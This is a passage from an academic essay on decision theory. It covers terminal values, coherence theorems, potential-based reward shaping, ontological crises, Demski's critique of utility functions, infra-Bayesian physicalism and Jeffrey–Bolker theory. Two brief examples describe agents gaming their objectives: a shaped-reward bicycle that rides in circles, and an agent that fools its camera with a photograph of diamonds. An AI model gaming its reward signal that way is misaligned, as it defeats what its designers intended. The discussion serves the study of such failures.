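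Without a discount ($\gamma=1$), a state must be worth at least as much as any state the agent can step to from it for certain, since the agent could always take that step. If the world is finite and the agent can get from any state to any other, then each state is worth at least as much as every other, so they are all equal. The same holds if its steps are uncertain, because it can keep trying until it arrives. The shared value might be 0, 10 or minus 500, which are all as consistent as Priest's active and passive rows. Whatever the value, the agent has no reason to do one thing rather than another.

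### A loop of three states

Consider someone who works to earn money, spends the money on food, and eats to get the energy to work. With $\gamma=0.9$ and no rewards, suppose they value having energy at 10. Food leads to energy, so it is worth 9. Money leads to food, so it is worth 8.1. But energy leads to money, so it must be worth 7.29. If the person keeps correcting the value of energy, it shrinks by the same proportion on every trip round the loop. After ten trips it is 0.42, and it converges to zero.

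The next table gives the values under three changes, each made separately.

| | energy | money | food |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| eating brings a reward of 1 | 2.99 | 3.32 | 3.69 |
| working costs 1 | −3.69 | −2.99 | −3.32 |
| money can buy a retirement worth 5 | 4.05 | 4.50 | 3.65 |

If eating brings a reward of 1, the person would rather have food than money, and money than energy, because the next meal is closer. If working brings a reward of −1 instead, all the values are negative, and a person who could rest forever with a reward of 0 would do so. In the last row, someone with money can leave the loop for retirement, an end state with an assigned value of 5. They choose to retire because retirement brings 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is more than another trip round the loop would bring.

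A cost is a negative reward. It stands for something the person dislikes apart from what it leads to. Even if working is bad only because it uses up an evening, losing the evening matters only if the person could have done something worthwhile with it. If there are no rewards anywhere, the evening was worth nothing.

An agent can have rewards and still be indifferent between all its actions in every state. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that, in discounted problems, this happens exactly when each state can be given a value $v(s)$ such that the reward for each action is $v(s)$ minus the expected discounted value of the next state. For example, if a state has value 10 and the agent can move to a state worth 10 or one worth 5, then with $\gamma=0.9$ the rewards are 1 for the first move and 5.5 for the second, and both moves are worth 10 in total. So rewards give an agent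 preferences between actions only if differences in the value of what follows don't exactly cancel the differences in reward.

### End values that stand for something further on

Someone who assigns a utility of 5 to retirement may want it only as a means to something else, such as gardening. Similarly, chess programs usually can't follow every line of play to checkmate, so they look some moves ahead and score the positions they reach. A simple program might count a pawn as 1 and a rook as 5. These scores serve as end values within the search, but they are estimates of how the game will go after the search stops.

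A person who denies terminal value could use end values in the same way. If someone asks what retirement is for, they can look further ahead and assign a value to what they find there. They can do this as often as anyone asks and have preferences to act on at every stage, so an endless chain of means is workable for someone who only ever looks at part of it.

It is hard to say what quantity the estimates approximate. If a chess program rates its position highly because it is a rook ahead, but it is about to be checkmated, we know its estimate is too high because the game has a result. If values are bounded and discounted, and there are no rewards beyond the horizon, the correct estimate for everything at the horizon is zero. A person who still assigns 5 to retirement is then either making a mistake or giving retirement a value that doesn't depend on what comes later. In the second case, retirement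 has terminal value for them.

### Checking values without knowing the goal

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, has shown how much one can check about an agent without knowing its ultimate goal. In his example, a player has a number between 0 and 99 and ten turns to change it, and only the final number scores points. To play well, the player can store the best final score still reachable from each number at each turn. Computer scientists call these stored values a cache.

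Suppose a player holding 23 at turn 5 can move to 22, 25 or 70, or stay at 23. The stored value of 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest of the four values stored for those numbers at turn 6. If it doesn't, the stored values contain an error, which we can detect from these five entries alone. The rule is the same whichever final numbers score well, because it depends only on the moves available. If the player's values pass every such check, and the values at the last turn match the scores, then always choosing the available number with the highest stored value gives the best possible result.

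An agent's values can be inconsistent with one another, not just with its goals, which helps someone who wants to keep part of the theory without terminal values. But a cache with the number 7 in every entry also passes every consistency check. The checks also don't determine the values at the last turn, which could be terminal values or estimates for a longer game.

One can also explain away any inconsistency by adding a reward. Suppose the player assigns a value of 12 to holding 23 at turn 5, but the best value available at the next turn is 10. A reward of 2 for holding 23 at turn 5 then makes the entry correct. One can do the same for every entry by working backwards from the last turn. Consistency therefore rules something out only if there's a limit on where rewards may occur.

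Wentworth and David Lorell impose such a limit in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. Their agent always knows what state it is in and what each action will do, and its reward depends only on the final state. They prove that some ways of behaving can't be optimal unless all final states are equally good.

The simplest case is an agent that could move to any state at any time but always stays where it is. Suppose the states are three towns. An agent that starts in the first could have ended up in the second, so if it was right to stay, the first is at least as good as the second. An agent that starts in the second also stays, so by the same reasoning the second is at least as good as the first. The same argument applies to the third, so all three are equally good.

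Suppose an agent can reach either of two final states from each of two starting points, and it ends up in one final state from the first starting point and in the other from the second. If its behaviour is optimal, the two final states must have the same value. Pairs like this can share members, forming chains of states with equal values. Wentworth and Lorell show that uniform values are the only ones that make an agent's behaviour optimal exactly when these chains connect all the final states. Otherwise, one can group the states that must have equal values, order the groups, and assign them unequal values that fit what the agent does.

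Wentworth and Lorell point out that the assumption of no earlier rewards is essential. Without it, any behaviour is optimal for some rewards, since one can reward the agent heavily for whatever it does. The agent that never leaves town, for example, may dislike moving. They argue that the theorem is therefore informative mainly about agents that plan for the distant future. They also warn that the proof fails if the agent is unsure what state it is in.

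One critic objected that the theorem assumes values for outcomes when the hard part is deriving them from preferences. This is a little unfair, because the proof constructs final values for some agents from their behaviour alone. But the proof assumes that only final states matter. It can show that an agent's behaviour doesn't fit any unequal final values, but not that agents in general must have such values.

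### Moving a reward along the chain

If rewards can fall anywhere, different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell studied this in 1999 to help machines learn faster without teaching them the wrong thing. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the problem using the example of a bicycle that receives −1 for every step and 100 for reaching its goal. To help it learn, a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had a similar problem in 1998, when their learning system rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

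The remedy is to give each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and to add to each step the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The bicycle example has no discount, and the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. The bicycle now loses 3 whenever it goes back, so going forward and back results in a net loss of 2, as it did originally.

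Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding $F$ never changes which behaviour is optimal. Over a long series of steps, the potential that the agent gains on entering a state cancels the potential it loses on leaving. With discounting and bounded potentials, the whole series of additions comes to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the agent starts, so it reduces the value of every available action by the same amount and doesn't change their order. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), this result applies to problems that never end or that end in a state the agent can't leave. If the agent stops after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the state where it stops remains in the total, which can change what the agent should do.

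We can use this to change what the worker in the three-state loop values for its own sake. Originally, only eating brought a reward, which was 1. If we give food a potential of 1, and energy and money a potential of 0, filling the cupboard brings a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and eating brings 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0. If food goes off before it is eaten, the worker loses 1. The original worker filled the cupboard in order to eat, while the new one likes a full cupboard, hates waste, and eats in order to earn the money to fill the cupboard again. Both make the same choices in every situation.

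If we set each state's potential equal to its value, every state's new value is zero, as Klassen observes. The best action in each state then has an expected reward of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so the agent can choose well without looking ahead. A patient planner with a distant goal therefore behaves the same way as someone who only avoids the next unpleasant step.

Wiewiora proves a related result about agents that learn from experience in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. One learner gets the extra rewards, while the other gets none but starts with correspondingly higher or lower estimates of what its actions are worth. The two always adjust their estimates by the same amounts, and for many ways of choosing actions their behavior is indistinguishable. So the same numbers can represent something the agent wants or something it expects.

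Economists and computer scientists have run into this problem when trying to infer people's rewards from their choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem for agents that usually, but not always, choose the better option. Even if we know how often they choose each action and how the world responds, we can recover their rewards only up to a potential. To narrow the rewards down further, we have to assume something about what they could be, for example that only experiences can be rewarding.

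This also limits what we can learn by offering someone a substitute. A mother's refusal to exchange her child for a similar one doesn't settle whether she values having this child or is averse to losing the child. We'd normally decide by asking the mother or considering what else we know about mothers.

### What the regress argument proves

One can move rewards along a chain but can't remove them all unless the agent was indifferent to begin with. This follows from the result in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, because the rewards that make every action optimal are the ones a potential can cancel on average. So if an agent discounts the future, has bounded values and prefers some action to another, it must have a reward, a cost or an assigned end value somewhere. Aristotle was right that, without terminal values, agents of this kind would have no reason to make bridles or do anything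 else.

But the argument doesn't establish what has terminal value, or that everyone's chains end in the same thing, although Aristotle went on to speak of a single chief good. In his notes, Reeve compares inferring "there is some good that everyone seeks" from "everyone seeks some good" to inferring that all boys love the same girl because each boy loves some girl. Reeve suggests that Aristotle could defend the inference if all the chains did end in the same thing, but that needs a separate argument.

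The regress argument doesn't prove that anything is good in itself, either. In *Intrinsic Value and the Argument from Regress*, Tanner (2007) claims only that it shows we need the *idea* of intrinsic value in moral thinking. The argument also leaves premise 5, that people's desire isn't empty, unproven. Most of us are confident that premise 5 is true, but our confidence comes from liking things, and someone who doubted that we like anything for its own sake would ask how we can tell that we do.

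The Bellman equation also assumes that we can divide the value of a step into a reward and the value of what follows. Someone who denies terminal value may say that this division is the mistake, and that setting every reward to zero misdescribes their view. They would then need a way to assign values without first separating the two.

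## Why give up a utility function over complete worlds?

Some decision theorists assign values directly to events, without first dividing each value into a reward and the value of what follows. They do this because they doubt that any real agent has a utility function over complete worlds, and because they think an agent that had one could no longer know how to apply it after learning some new physics. They weren't led to this approach by doubts about whether people want things for their own sake.

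### Reductive utility

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, attacked a view that he called reductive utility. He called his case orthodox because he wanted to keep expected utility theory and drop only a common picture of it. The picture has three tenets:

- Worlds are physical. Each possible world is a configuration of the universe's basic stuff, such as quarks or vibrating strings.
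- A utility function gives each world a number, and these numbers represent a rational agent's preferences.
- The utility function is computable. A computer that can look up any fact about a world can work out the world's utility as precisely as one likes, and then stop.

The second tenet leaves no room for uncertainty about value once all the facts about a world are in. Someone who knew where every particle in a lobster was could still wonder whether it was wrong to boil it, but only because they hadn't worked out something that follows from the particles. The computability tenet seems natural because an agent that uses its utility function presumably has to be able to calculate it. (Whether an agent could sensibly have preferences that break this tenet is a separate problem.)

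Demski worried from the start that he might be attacking a straw man, since he couldn't recall anyone defending the whole view in writing. He later admitted that he had set up a false dichotomy. He had wanted to argue that beliefs can be about events without any underlying worlds, that utilities can be assigned to events in the same way, and that uncomputable utilities seem less strange when they are. Instead of arguing for each point separately, he combined the opposite assumptions into a single view and argued against that. He added that Richard Jeffrey seemed to have had most of these insights decades earlier.

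The admission matters because one can reject some of the tenets and keep the others. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem also works for outcomes smaller than complete worlds, such as holidays. Savage's outcomes tend to become complete worlds, but he didn't require them to be described in terms of physics. So an argument against using physical worlds as outcomes isn't by itself an argument against utility functions.

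### When atoms turn out to have parts

Physicists have changed their minds more than once about what the world is made of. Suppose an agent wants diamonds and believes that matter consists of indivisible atoms of various kinds, and that a diamond is a lattice of carbon atoms. For this agent, a world is a list of atoms with their kinds and positions, and the utility of a world is the number of carbon atoms in diamond lattices.

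Then the agent learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and it starts describing worlds by listing those. Its old rule was to count carbon atoms. The new lists have no entry for carbon atoms, so the rule doesn't assign a number to any of these lists. The agent can now predict what will happen better than before, but it can no longer rank the possibilities.

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of its environment. His example was an agent that tries to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. In quantum physics, atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and a quantum model may not include them. An agent that adopts such a model has to decide what its goal means in that model before it can plan.

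The obvious repair for the diamond agent is to count any nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight and slowly decays into nitrogen. Suppose the agent can keep one of two diamonds. The first has 1,000 atoms of ordinary carbon, and the second has 1,010 atoms, 20 of them carbon-14. If the agent counts every nucleus with six protons, it should keep the second. If it counts only the ordinary ones, the second diamond scores 990, and it should keep the first. Under the old theory, the agent would have counted all 1,010, but only because that theory didn't distinguish the two kinds. So the repair requires deciding what the agent wants, which the old utility function doesn't settle.

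An agent could avoid the crisis if its utility function were about its own observations, since a camera produces the same sort of pictures whatever physicists discover. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change its environment. Any signal the agent receives is only a proxy for those changes, and the agent may learn to manipulate that signal. For example, an agent that wanted to *see* diamonds could hold a photograph of some in front of its camera.

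### Carrying a goal over to a new theory

De Blanc's own answer was to translate. If we can say which old state each new state corresponds to, we can give the new state the old one's utility. The correspondence needn't be exact, so he used probabilities. Let $U_0$ be the old utility function and $\varphi(t\mid s)$ the probability that new state $s$ corresponds to old state $t$. The utility of $s$ is then

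$$U_1(s)=\sum_t \varphi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t).$$

To find $\varphi$, one looks for a pair of translations, one from the new model to the old and one back, that allow either model to be used to make the other's predictions. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the prediction back should give nearly the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will see should agree. De Blanc added up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and had a program search for translations that made the total small.

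He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five cells. In the best translation from ten runs of the program, each end corresponded to the same end of the old corridor, the second cell to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle cell corresponded to the old second or third with a probability of about a half each. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right end, as one would hope.

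We can use the same translation for a goal that de Blanc didn't consider, standing in the third cell of the original four.

| goal in the four-cell corridor | cell 1 | cell 2 | cell 3 | cell 4 | cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stand in the last cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| stand in the third cell | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

In the old corridor, the third cell from the left was also the second from the right. In the new corridor these are different cells, and the translation favours the second from the right. That is reasonable, but an agent that had chosen the cell for being third from the left would disagree. As with carbon-14, the new model raises a question that couldn't come up in the old one, and de Blanc's procedure settles it from the structure of the two models, without further information about what the agent cares about.

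De Blanc didn't claim to have solved the problem. He called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the search takes too much computation for large models. He also suggested studying how people handle their own ontological crises. For example, most people still want tables after learning that tables are mostly empty space.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel raise a different objection in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. They imagine an agent that wants paperclips, describes physics in terms of quantum fields, and expects the world to follow simple laws. If every hypothesis it considers includes a translation from fields into paperclips, then hypotheses about paperclips become simple to state, and the agent will take seriously the idea that a constant of nature doubles if all the paperclips are red. Stated in terms of fields alone, that law would be enormously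 complicated, and the agent would dismiss it. So an agent that adds such a translation to its physics to keep its goals can damage its beliefs.

### Friends, tables and fairness

Even if physics never changed again, few people would care about particles rather than their friends, a table their grandfather made, or whether somebody divided the cake fairly. Demski pointed out that if the universe consists of quarks and utility depends on beauty and consciousness, the utility function has to contain a beauty detector and a consciousness detector.

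Suppose someone wants their friend Maria to be happy. A utility function over configurations of particles would have to identify which particles, if any, make up Maria in every possible universe, including those where she has moved to Chile or was never born. It would then have to determine from how those particles move whether she is happy. To detect fairness, it would also have to identify promises and needs among the particles.

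A utility function over complete worlds is coherent. If two worlds can't differ in who is happy without differing in their particles, then some rule connects particles to happiness, whether or not anyone could write it down. But such a function is a strange place to begin an account of what somebody prefers, since people knew which friends they liked for thousands of years before anyone had heard of quarks. Demski proposed starting from the agent instead. The agent infers both tables and quarks from its experience, so it can have beliefs about either and value either without first reducing one to the other.

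One could accept all of this and still keep a utility function by dropping only the tenet that worlds are physical. In discussion with Demski, Kosoy argued that if she cares about people, her utility function comes with a model of what a person is. The function applies to a world of people and ordinary objects, and she learns about microscopic physics later, as a more detailed account of how that world behaves.

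Demski doubted that people's values fit a single vocabulary of this kind. Someone might want beautiful things to exist even if nobody ever sees them, and it's unclear what sort of object that wish is about. Someone else might be torn between the outlooks of classical economics and of a hippie, which deal largely with different things. They would have to do some philosophy to combine the two, and they might never finish. Kosoy answered that human preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, and that one shouldn't expect principles of rationality to determine how they change. If she is right, a person could have a utility function at any one time and replace it as they think things over. This view keeps the utility function but offers much less guidance on how someone should think when two outlooks conflict.

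### Nobody has surveyed a world

Someone deciding whether to go to a wedding may look forward to the dinner and dread the dancing. They don't consider whether it will rain in Lima that day, although a complete world would include that detail. Demski found it hard to believe that people have a utility function even approximately, and much easier to believe that "humans have expectations on propositions".

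A reader of his essay replied that we can use a function without inspecting everything it applies to. We understand squaring without having squared every number. Similarly, the rule "the more of my friends are alive, the better" ranks many worlds that nobody has imagined. Another reader gave the example of a general who wants to win a war. He can't calculate his chance of winning from everything he knows, but he can often tell that one move would improve it more than another. Perhaps people use their utility functions in the same way, acting on rough comparisons of a quantity they never calculate.

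These replies show that a utility function could summarise someone's preferences without being part of how they think. But the person must still have those preferences. If the prizes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are complete worlds, nobody comes close to meeting their completeness condition, because we've never considered a single complete world, let alone compared two lotteries over such worlds. This seems to me a strong objection to saying that people have utility functions over worlds.

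 It is weaker against the claim that an ideally rational agent would have one.

In practice, decision theorists work with much less than a complete world. The walker with the umbrella had three outcomes to consider, and Savage meant his axioms for "small worlds" like the cook's choice about the sixth egg. Demski replied that the numbers in a small world have to come from outside it. The walker valued being dry but encumbered at 5. If they then realize they might meet a friend who has no umbrella, they have to split that outcome in two. Suppose they think a meeting is as likely as not, and value the walk at 7 if they can shelter the friend and at 3 if nobody turns up. The average is 5, so the finer description agrees with the coarser one. If the average had been 6, they would have had to correct one of the numbers.

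The walker can keep checking coarse descriptions against finer ones without ever needing a finest description. Demski thinks there may not be one, since it always seems possible to add another detail to an imagined world. The theory of value on events makes agreement between coarser and finer descriptions its basic requirement.

### A utility function that survives new physics

In her review of Demski's essay, Kosoy granted that the ontology problem is real but thought that valuing events offers "only some hint of a solution at best". A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent describes events and how observations change the values it gives them. One would then have to prove that such an agent does well.

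Suppose the diamond agent gives a value to the event "there is a diamond in the box" and has no utility function over worlds. When it learns that atoms have parts, that event keeps its value, so the agent doesn't lose all its preferences. If it is unsure whether a lattice of carbon-14 counts as a diamond, it can act on the probability that it does. But to use its new physics, it has to work out the probability that the box contains a diamond, given some arrangement of protons, neutrons and electrons. That is much the same job as de Blanc's translation, and the theory of value on events doesn't explain how to do it.

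Kosoy also argued that giving up the utility function is unnecessary, because infra-Bayesian physicalism solves the problem while keeping one. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, she explained that infra-Bayesianism is meant for learners whose environment may not match any hypothesis they can consider. Where an ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution, an infra-Bayesian agent has, roughly, a set of them. It doesn't treat any of them as more likely than the others, and it chooses the action whose worst expected loss across the set is smallest.

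In the physicalist part of the theory, Kosoy and Appel attach value to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to the physical states themselves. Roughly, the universe carries out a computation if something in it depends on the result. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later development of the theory, illustrates this with 7 × 9. If nobody ever multiplied the two numbers or laid out 63 things in a 7 by 9 grid, nothing in the universe would depend on the answer.

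An agent that wants diamonds starts from a theory in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as classical chemistry. Its utility function ranks the histories this theory describes, and a history counts as real if the universe runs the computation that simulates it. When the agent learns new physics, it changes its mind about which computations the universe runs, but its utility function stays the same. Definitions of "diamond" from different theories might agree in our universe but not in others, and Kosoy and Appel regard the choice between them as a matter of definition. They left open what to do if the theory that defines diamonds involves chance.

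The original theory has an odd restriction called the monotonicity principle. Roughly, it can never be worse for the universe to carry out more computations. Kosoy's example is a selfish agent that cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Seeing both must be at least as good as seeing just one, and seeing either must be at least as good as seeing neither. So for a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, no matter how painful life would be.

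The restriction arises because the agent plans for the worst case and can never rule out that a computation is running. However closely it has looked at the world, some finer detail might depend on the computation. If the agent dreads a certain computation, that computation will be running in the worst case whatever the agent does, so its dread can't affect its choices.

Kosoy and Appel conceded that people seem able to imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. Among other responses, they suggested that humans aren't perfect physicalists, or that we could simply accept the principle. Kosoy later called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and said that every solution she knew of had some strange philosophical drawback. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has since removed the restriction by changing the definitions. In effect, the agent now assumes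 that a computation isn't running unless the agent's hypothesis implies that it must be. Kosoy still thinks that an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't, which limits what anyone could prove about how well the agent learns.

So changes in physics don't force anyone to give up utility functions, at least if the revised theory holds up, but they make it unwise to define one on whatever physicists currently think is basic. Kosoy's utility function also takes a complete description as its input, covering the results of all the relevant computations and which of them the universe carries out. Nobody can survey that any better than they can survey the particles, so her reply doesn't answer Demski's doubt about whether people have such functions.

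All the agents in these arguments could have terminal values. De Blanc's agent wants to stand at the end of a corridor, apparently for no further reason. Someone who has never thought about complete worlds can want Maria to be happy, and want it for her sake, whether we assign the utility to an event, a computation or a configuration of quarks.

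## How can expected utility be defined on events alone?

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave both probabilities and values to events such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I have a swim with friends", which he called propositions. An agent can use his theory without giving a number to a complete world. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind the theory. According to Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, he first studied the mathematics in the hope of proving something about the structures used in quantum mechanics, which he never came close to doing.

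### Comparing pieces of news

*Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision* (Joyce, 2000) explains preference between events in terms of news. An agent prefers one event to another if, all things considered, she would rather learn that the first is true. The desirability of an event $A$, written $V(A)$, is a number that measures how welcome the news of $A$ would be. The agent doesn't need to have any influence over the event. For example, she can find sunshine tomorrow more desirable than rain.

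If $A$ and $B$ are events, then so are "A and B" ($A\wedge B$), "A or B" ($A\vee B$) and "not A" ($\neg A$). Bolker also assumed that one can divide any event into two smaller ones, both possible. Broome (1990) illustrates this in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* with a refreshing swim with friends, which Savage had used as an example of an outcome. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, if they do they may or may not drown, and there is always a further question. A complete world would be an event that leaves no question open, so Bolker's assumption rules out such events.

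The theory uses only events and the ways of joining them, which is why it appealed to Demski in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, though one can still picture an event as a set of worlds, as Broome does. The theory leaves out impossible events, like rain and no rain at the same time and place, because nobody could ever learn that one was true. It also leaves out any other event to which the agent gives a probability of zero.

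### The averaging rule

If $A$ and $B$ can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is

$$V(A\vee B)=\frac{P(A)V(A)+P(B)V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

In his notes on *Utility*, Schwarz explains the rule using a picnic that will take place in one of three parks. Suppose the parks have these numbers:

| | probability | desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Park | 0.3 | 10 |
| Buckeye Park | 0.1 | 6 |
| Cedar Park | 0.6 | 1 |

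The news that the picnic will be in Alder or Buckeye is worth (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6) / 0.4 = 9. That is close to Alder's 10 because Alder is three times as likely as Buckeye. Nobody who likes Alder best should be happier to hear "Alder or Buckeye" than "Alder", so we can't just add the two desirabilities, which would give 16. We divide by 0.4 because the news would rule out Cedar. If we didn't, the news would be worth only 3.6, and any unlikely event would be worth close to zero just because it was unlikely.

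For all three parks together, the rule gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2. Averaging the 9 for "Alder or Buckeye" with Cedar gives the same answer, 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.2, and so does any other way of grouping the possibilities. Joyce calls this partition invariance and thinks every reasonable theory of choice must have it, because people making real decisions never list everything they care about. Savage's formula is sure to give the right answer only if the act and the state together settle everything the person cares about.

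We already know the picnic will be in one of the three parks, so the value of that event, 4.2, is the baseline. An event is good news if it is worth more than 4.2 and bad news if it is worth less. Many authors set the baseline to zero, which here would mean subtracting 4.2 from every value.

With the numbers in hand, we can work backwards from desirabilities to beliefs. If $T$ is an event that is certain to be true, the averaging rule gives

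$$P(A)=\frac{V(T)-V(\neg A)}{V(A)-V(\neg A)}$$

whenever $A$ and $\neg A$ aren't equally desirable. For Cedar Park, this comes to (4.2 − 9) / (1 − 9) = 0.6, as it should. The formula needs the actual numbers, though, and someone who knows only how an agent ranks events usually can't recover them.

Acts are events too, so the rule also applies to them. Suppose that exactly one of the states $S_1,\dots,S_n$ is true. Then

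$$V(A)=\sum_i P(S_i\mid A)\,V(A\wedge S_i).$$

As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out, this is the standard formula for expected utility if the states are independent of the act. The walker from the first section therefore gets the same expected utilities as before, 5 for taking the umbrella and 4 for leaving it.

### What the agent's preferences must be like

So far we have taken the probabilities and desirabilities for granted. Bolker showed when preferences alone can supply them. Write $A\succeq B$ if $A$ is at least as welcome as $B$, $A\succ B$ if it is more welcome, and $A\sim B$ if they are equally welcome. He used four axioms:

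- Ordering: for any $A$, $B$ and $C$, either $A\succeq B$ or $B\succeq A$, and if $A\succeq B$ and $B\succeq C$, then $A\succeq C$.
- Averaging: if $A$ and $B$ exclude each other, then $A\succ B$ implies $A\succ A\vee B\succ B$, and $A\sim B$ implies $A\sim A\vee B\sim B$.
- Impartiality: suppose $A$, $B$ and $C$ all exclude one another, $A\sim B$, $C$ is not equally welcome, and $A\vee C\sim B\vee C$. Then $A\vee D\sim B\vee D$ for every $D$ that excludes both $A$ and $B$.
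- Continuity: suppose the events $A_1,A_2,\dots$ grow towards $A$ (each implies the next, and $A$ is true exactly when at least one of them is) or shrink towards it (each follows from the next, and $A$ is true exactly when all of them are). If $B\succ A\succ C$, then from some point on $B\succ A_n\succ C$.

The ordering axiom requires an agent to rank all events on a single scale. Real people haven't compared every pair of events, just as they haven't compared every pair of worlds. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, thinks the requirement is still reasonable if we take it to mean that the agent could fill in the gaps without breaking the other axioms.

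The averaging axiom ranks "A or B" between A and B, and is the theory's closest equivalent to independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom covers mixtures in any proportion, while Jeffrey's agent considers only an "or", in which each event keeps the probability it already had. Broome correctly concludes that the theory doesn't need the much-criticised independence axiom, but this doesn't help everyone who makes Allais's choices. If people who make those choices insist that only the money matters, no desirabilities fit their choices, just as no utilities did.

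Impartiality provides a test of whether two equally welcome events are equally likely. Suppose the picnicker likes Buckeye as much as Alder, so that both are worth 10. "Alder or Cedar" is then worth (3 + 0.6) / 0.9 = 4, but "Buckeye or Cedar" is worth only (1 + 0.6) / 0.7, or about 2.3, because Alder is likelier than Buckeye and so raises the average more. If the two mixtures had been equally welcome, Alder and Buckeye would have been equally likely. The axiom requires the test to give the same result when anything else replaces Cedar.

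Broome finds this somewhat unsatisfactory, because we are supposed to derive the averaging rule from an axiom that we have to use the rule to explain. He adds that Savage's test for equal probability has the same defect.

Continuity prevents sudden jumps in preference. If the news that a parcel will arrive eventually is better than the news of a sunny day, then so is the news that it will arrive within *n* days, for large enough *n*. This requires "it arrives eventually" to be an event, so Bolker assumed that the set of events contains the "or" of any collection of its members, including infinite collections.

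Bolker (1966), in *Functions resembling quotients of measures*, proved the mathematical theorem, and Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, interpreted it for Jeffrey's theory. If preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a probability $P$ and a second function $N$ such that

$$A\succeq B\quad\text{if and only if}\quad\frac{N(A)}{P(A)}\ge\frac{N(B)}{P(B)}.$$

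$P$ and $N$ both add up over mutually exclusive events, but $N$ can be negative. The desirability $V(A)$ is the ratio $N(A)/P(A)$, so $N(A)=P(A)V(A)$. The averaging rule follows because $N(A\vee B)=N(A)+N(B)$ when $A$ and $B$ are mutually exclusive. In the original picnic example, $N$ is 3 for Alder and 0.6 for each of the other two parks.

In his later paper, Bolker describes how much of this depends on impartiality. For a level $x$ on the desirability scale, multiplying an event's probability by how far its desirability falls short of $x$ gives $xP(A)-N(A)$, which is zero exactly when $x$ is the desirability of $A$. An agent whose preferences satisfy the other axioms but not impartiality still has some quantity that adds up over events and is zero when $x$ is the event's own level. But the weight of an event can vary with the level of comparison, so this quantity may not come from a single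 probability function. Bolker has asked decision theorists whether an interesting theory of such agents exists.

### How desirabilities change with learning

Schwarz describes someone who wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting it on hearing that Bob will be there, and wants it again on hearing that there will be free beer. We can reproduce this with fixed desirabilities. Suppose staying at home is worth 0 whatever happens at the party, and an invitation is worth 4 if Bob isn't going. If Bob is going, the invitation is worth 2 with free beer and −3 without. The person thinks there is a one in four chance that Bob is going and, if he is, a one in five chance of free beer. An invitation to a party with Bob is then worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × (−3) = −2, and an invitation to the party is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (−2) = 2.5.

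When the guest learns that Bob is going, the value of the invitation drops from 2.5 to −2. When they learn about the beer, it rises to 2. In general, after an agent learns $E$, the new desirability of $A$ is the old desirability of "A and E":

$$V_E(A)=V(A\wedge E).$$

This is because learning $E$ leaves no probability on the ways in which $A$ could be true without $E$. "I'm invited" now means to the guest what "I'm invited and Bob is going" would have meant before. The rule assumes that the agent's beliefs have changed and its tastes haven't. (Anyone who keeps the baseline at zero has to subtract $V(E)$ as well, because once the agent knows $E$, it is no longer news.)

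Learning can also leave an event without a desirability. If the guest is certain that Bob is going, then "I'm invited and Bob isn't going" has probability zero, and the theory assigns it no desirability. This is awkward when agents are certain of their own choices. Joyce notes that a person who is sure they will do A may still want to say that B would have been better than C, which they can't do using Jeffrey's formula. Joyce therefore uses a kind of conditional probability that is defined even when the condition has probability zero.

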